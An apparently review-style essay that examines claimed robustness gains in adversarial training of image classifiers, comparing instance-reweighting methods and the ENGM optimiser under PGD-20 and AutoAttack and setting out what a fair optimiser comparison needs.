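One change to the attack removed the reported advantage of geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method's published robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.8%, against 46.7% for plain adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and multiplied its scores by 10 before computing the attack's cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack against the plainly trained network, whose accuracy rose to 52.6%, so its worst PGD-20 result was still 46.7%. The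 flaw was easy to miss because running PGD for 200 steps had barely affected the reweighted network.

The scale of the scores matters because an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes each wrong class's score up in proportion to the probability that the network gives that class. Suppose that the correct class has a score of 1, its closest rival 0.8, and the other eight classes 0. The rival then receives only 22% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that have little chance of overtaking the correct one. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, the rival receives 99.7%. Closely bunched scores therefore weaken the attack, even though a small push towards the rival would change the label.

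Kanai and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with geometry-aware reweighting by measuring the margin on each attacked training image, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Plain training produced two groups of images, one with large margins and one with margins near zero. With reweighting, almost all the images were in a single group near zero. Reweighting had lowered the margins of the easy images, because they now counted for so little in the loss, and had not raised those of the hard ones. Under AutoAttack, a PreActResNet-18 trained with reweighting had an accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 48.0% for plain training.

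Sow, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern, and their own method only partly avoids it. Their method, DONE, gives each image a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/r}$, where $\ell_i$ is its adversarial loss and $r$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The changes from plain training with momentum SGD on CIFAR-10 are:

| Method | Change under PGD-20 | Change under AutoAttack |
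|---|---|---|
| Geometry-aware reweighting | +5.5 | −4.1 |
| MAIL, which weights images by their margin in probability | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| DONE, with plain gradient steps in the attack | +8.2 | +0.4 |
| ENGM | +2.2 | +2.5 |

Two other versions of DONE lost 0.7 and 1.0 points under AutoAttack while gaining more than nine points under PGD-20. On SVHN, however, one version gained 2.9 points under AutoAttack, so emphasising hard images can sometimes improve robustness.

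### Whether ENGM escapes the problem

Most of ENGM's gain survives AutoAttack, which is the main evidence in its favour. The close match between its gains under PGD-20 and AutoAttack is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dabouei and colleagues ran PGD-20 with the margin loss, which directly targets the closest rival class. That version of the attack would have caught much of the false robustness that earlier evaluations missed, so we would expect it to agree with AutoAttack. The name "PGD-20" does not specify which loss the attack maximises, and PGD results are particularly sensitive to such details, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out.

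There is also reason to think that ENGM avoids bunched scores. It reduces the influence of images with long gradients, which are mostly the hard ones, whereas geometry-aware reweighting reduces the influence of easy images. ENGM leaves short gradients unchanged, so easy images keep their full weight and the method should not shrink their margins. Dabouei and colleagues did not report margins, but they could check this directly on their trained networks.

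Plain training on TinyImageNet is again the exception. ENGM gains 3.8 points there under PGD-20 but only 1.6 under AutoAttack. More than half of the apparent improvement disappears, a larger share than in any other row.

Training need not always play down hard images, because Kanai and colleagues improved robustness by emphasising them. For the 40% of images with the smallest margins, their method replaces cross-entropy with a one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and pushes margins up harder. It reached 49.4% under AutoAttack on PreActResNet-18, practically the same as the 49.2% that ENGM, which plays down hard images, reached on ResNet-18. Both methods beat their baselines. Kanai and colleagues believe that theirs works mainly by fitting the training images better, while ENGM's most visible effect is less overfitting. Kanai and colleagues' result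 would be hard to explain if ENGM's gains came only from limiting the harm done by hard images.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* explains that the leaderboard's maintainers invite attacks adapted to particular defences, to prevent researchers from fitting their methods to AutoAttack. According to the leaderboard, MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training, appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an adapted attack that approximates the operation's gradient later lowered it to 73.1%. The 75.3% that Bunzel recorded as the best on the list was therefore too high. On CIFAR-100, the leaderboard shows that an apparent gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 0.4.

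Those illusory gains are about as large as ENGM's. ENGM is less likely to fail this way, since it leaves the network's operations unchanged and affects only which weights training finds. But geometry-aware reweighting also left the operations unchanged, so an adaptive attack on a network trained with ENGM would be worth running.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of an outer optimiser should have:

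- a learning rate and weight decay tuned separately for each optimiser;
- equal computation;
- several runs with different random seeds, and their spread;
- checkpoints chosen without using the test images;
- a strong attack at the end.

Dabouei and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack and chose their checkpoints on 1,000 held-out images. They selected checkpoints more carefully than Kanai and colleagues, who used test accuracy to decide when to stop training. It is less clear whether Dabouei and colleagues also kept the test images out of the choice of ENGM's threshold.

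The ENGM results are averages of three runs, reported without the spread. Kanai and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.2 points for plain training of PreActResNet-18 and 0.5 for WideResNet-34-10. If ENGM's runs have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25. Chance is then unlikely to explain gains of two points that recur in twelve settings, but it could account for a fair part of the 1.28-point gain on the WideResNet.

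Tuning is the bigger problem, because momentum SGD ran at its standard settings, while ENGM had the same settings plus a threshold chosen for the results it gave. Dabouei and colleagues report no search over learning rates, but in a side experiment they varied the weight decay for both optimisers and found momentum SGD much more sensitive to it. They present this as a strength of ENGM, which it is for someone with no time to tune. But it also means that tuning can improve momentum SGD more, so a comparison at fixed settings favours ENGM.

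Results from other groups suggest that some of the momentum SGD baselines were weak. These are accuracies under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Objective | SGD, Dabouei and colleagues | SGD, Jin and colleagues | SGD, Kanai and colleagues | SGD, Pang and colleagues | ENGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| TRADES | 47.9 | 48.6 | 48.8 | – | 50.1 |
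| MART | 48.3 | – | 46.9 | – | 50.5 |
| TRADES with AWP | 50.1 | 51.7 | – | – | 51.9 |

ENGM still beats the best momentum SGD result in each row, by 0.7 points with plain training, 1.3 with TRADES, 2.2 with MART and 0.2 with AWP. With plain training, its natural accuracy is also about a point higher than in Pang and colleagues' run. On CIFAR-100, Dabouei and colleagues report stronger momentum SGD baselines than Kanai and colleagues, by 0.8 points for plain training and 3.7 for TRADES, so their baselines were not weak in every case.

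The groups used different network variants, schedules and ways of choosing checkpoints, and together such details can matter as much as the optimiser. MART was 1.1 points less robust than plain training in Kanai and colleagues' runs but 1.5 points more robust in Dabouei and colleagues' runs, both on CIFAR-10. This 2.6-point difference is larger than ENGM's average gain.

Exact ENGM's updates take eight times as long, so equal computation is the condition it fails most clearly. Running momentum SGD for eight times as many epochs would be a poor control, because robust overfitting would set in, but the extra time could be used to train a larger network. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, moving from PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised the accuracy of plain training under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 51.9%, an increase nearly twice that from ENGM. N-ENGM is more practical, but its gain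 of 1.3 points with plain training of ResNet-18 is about the size of the difference between the momentum SGD runs in the table, so a tuned baseline matters even more for it than for ENGM.

All of these ENGM results come from the group that proposed the method. Sow and colleagues later compared ways of reweighting images, and Yan and colleagues compared Muon with momentum SGD, AdamW and sharpness-aware minimisation, but neither group included ENGM. The most useful replication would train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with N-ENGM, ENGM and momentum SGD, search over learning rate and weight decay for all three, and report the spread of results.

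### Beside larger networks and more data

Even if ENGM's gains hold in full, they are small compared with those from extra training images. When Kanai and colleagues added a million synthetic images, plain adversarial training of WideResNet-28-10 reached 59.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the extra images, the slightly larger WideResNet-34-10 reached 51.9%. ENGM's best result, with AWP and no extra images, was 57.5%.

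The leading networks have much higher robust accuracy. As of April 2026, the strongest CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, excluding MeanSparse, was a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 93.7% natural and 73.7% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, had 75.2% natural and 42.7% robust accuracy. ENGM's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 30.5%, with the far smaller ResNet-18. RobustBench lists each network's architecture and extra data but not its optimiser, so the rankings cannot show whether a different update rule would have helped.

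It is hard to predict whether ENGM would add anything at that scale. If it works by limiting the memorisation of a few thousand hard images, it should help less when hundreds of millions of new images are added. Other methods have had mixed results with extra data. ME-A's gain with TRADES was no smaller with extra images, but the S2O penalty added little to a network trained with generated ones. A one-point gain would also matter more at 73.7%, where further progress is hard to achieve, than at 47%, where a larger network or AWP would give the same improvement.

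ENGM has also been tested only on image classifiers with up to 48 million weights. Nobile and Grohs's GPT-2 experiment is only weak evidence about language models, because the benefit of clipping was tiny and they trained without an adversary. Dabouei and colleagues' reasoning implies that an adversary would lengthen the gradients and make clipping more useful, but the GPT-2 experiment cannot test that.
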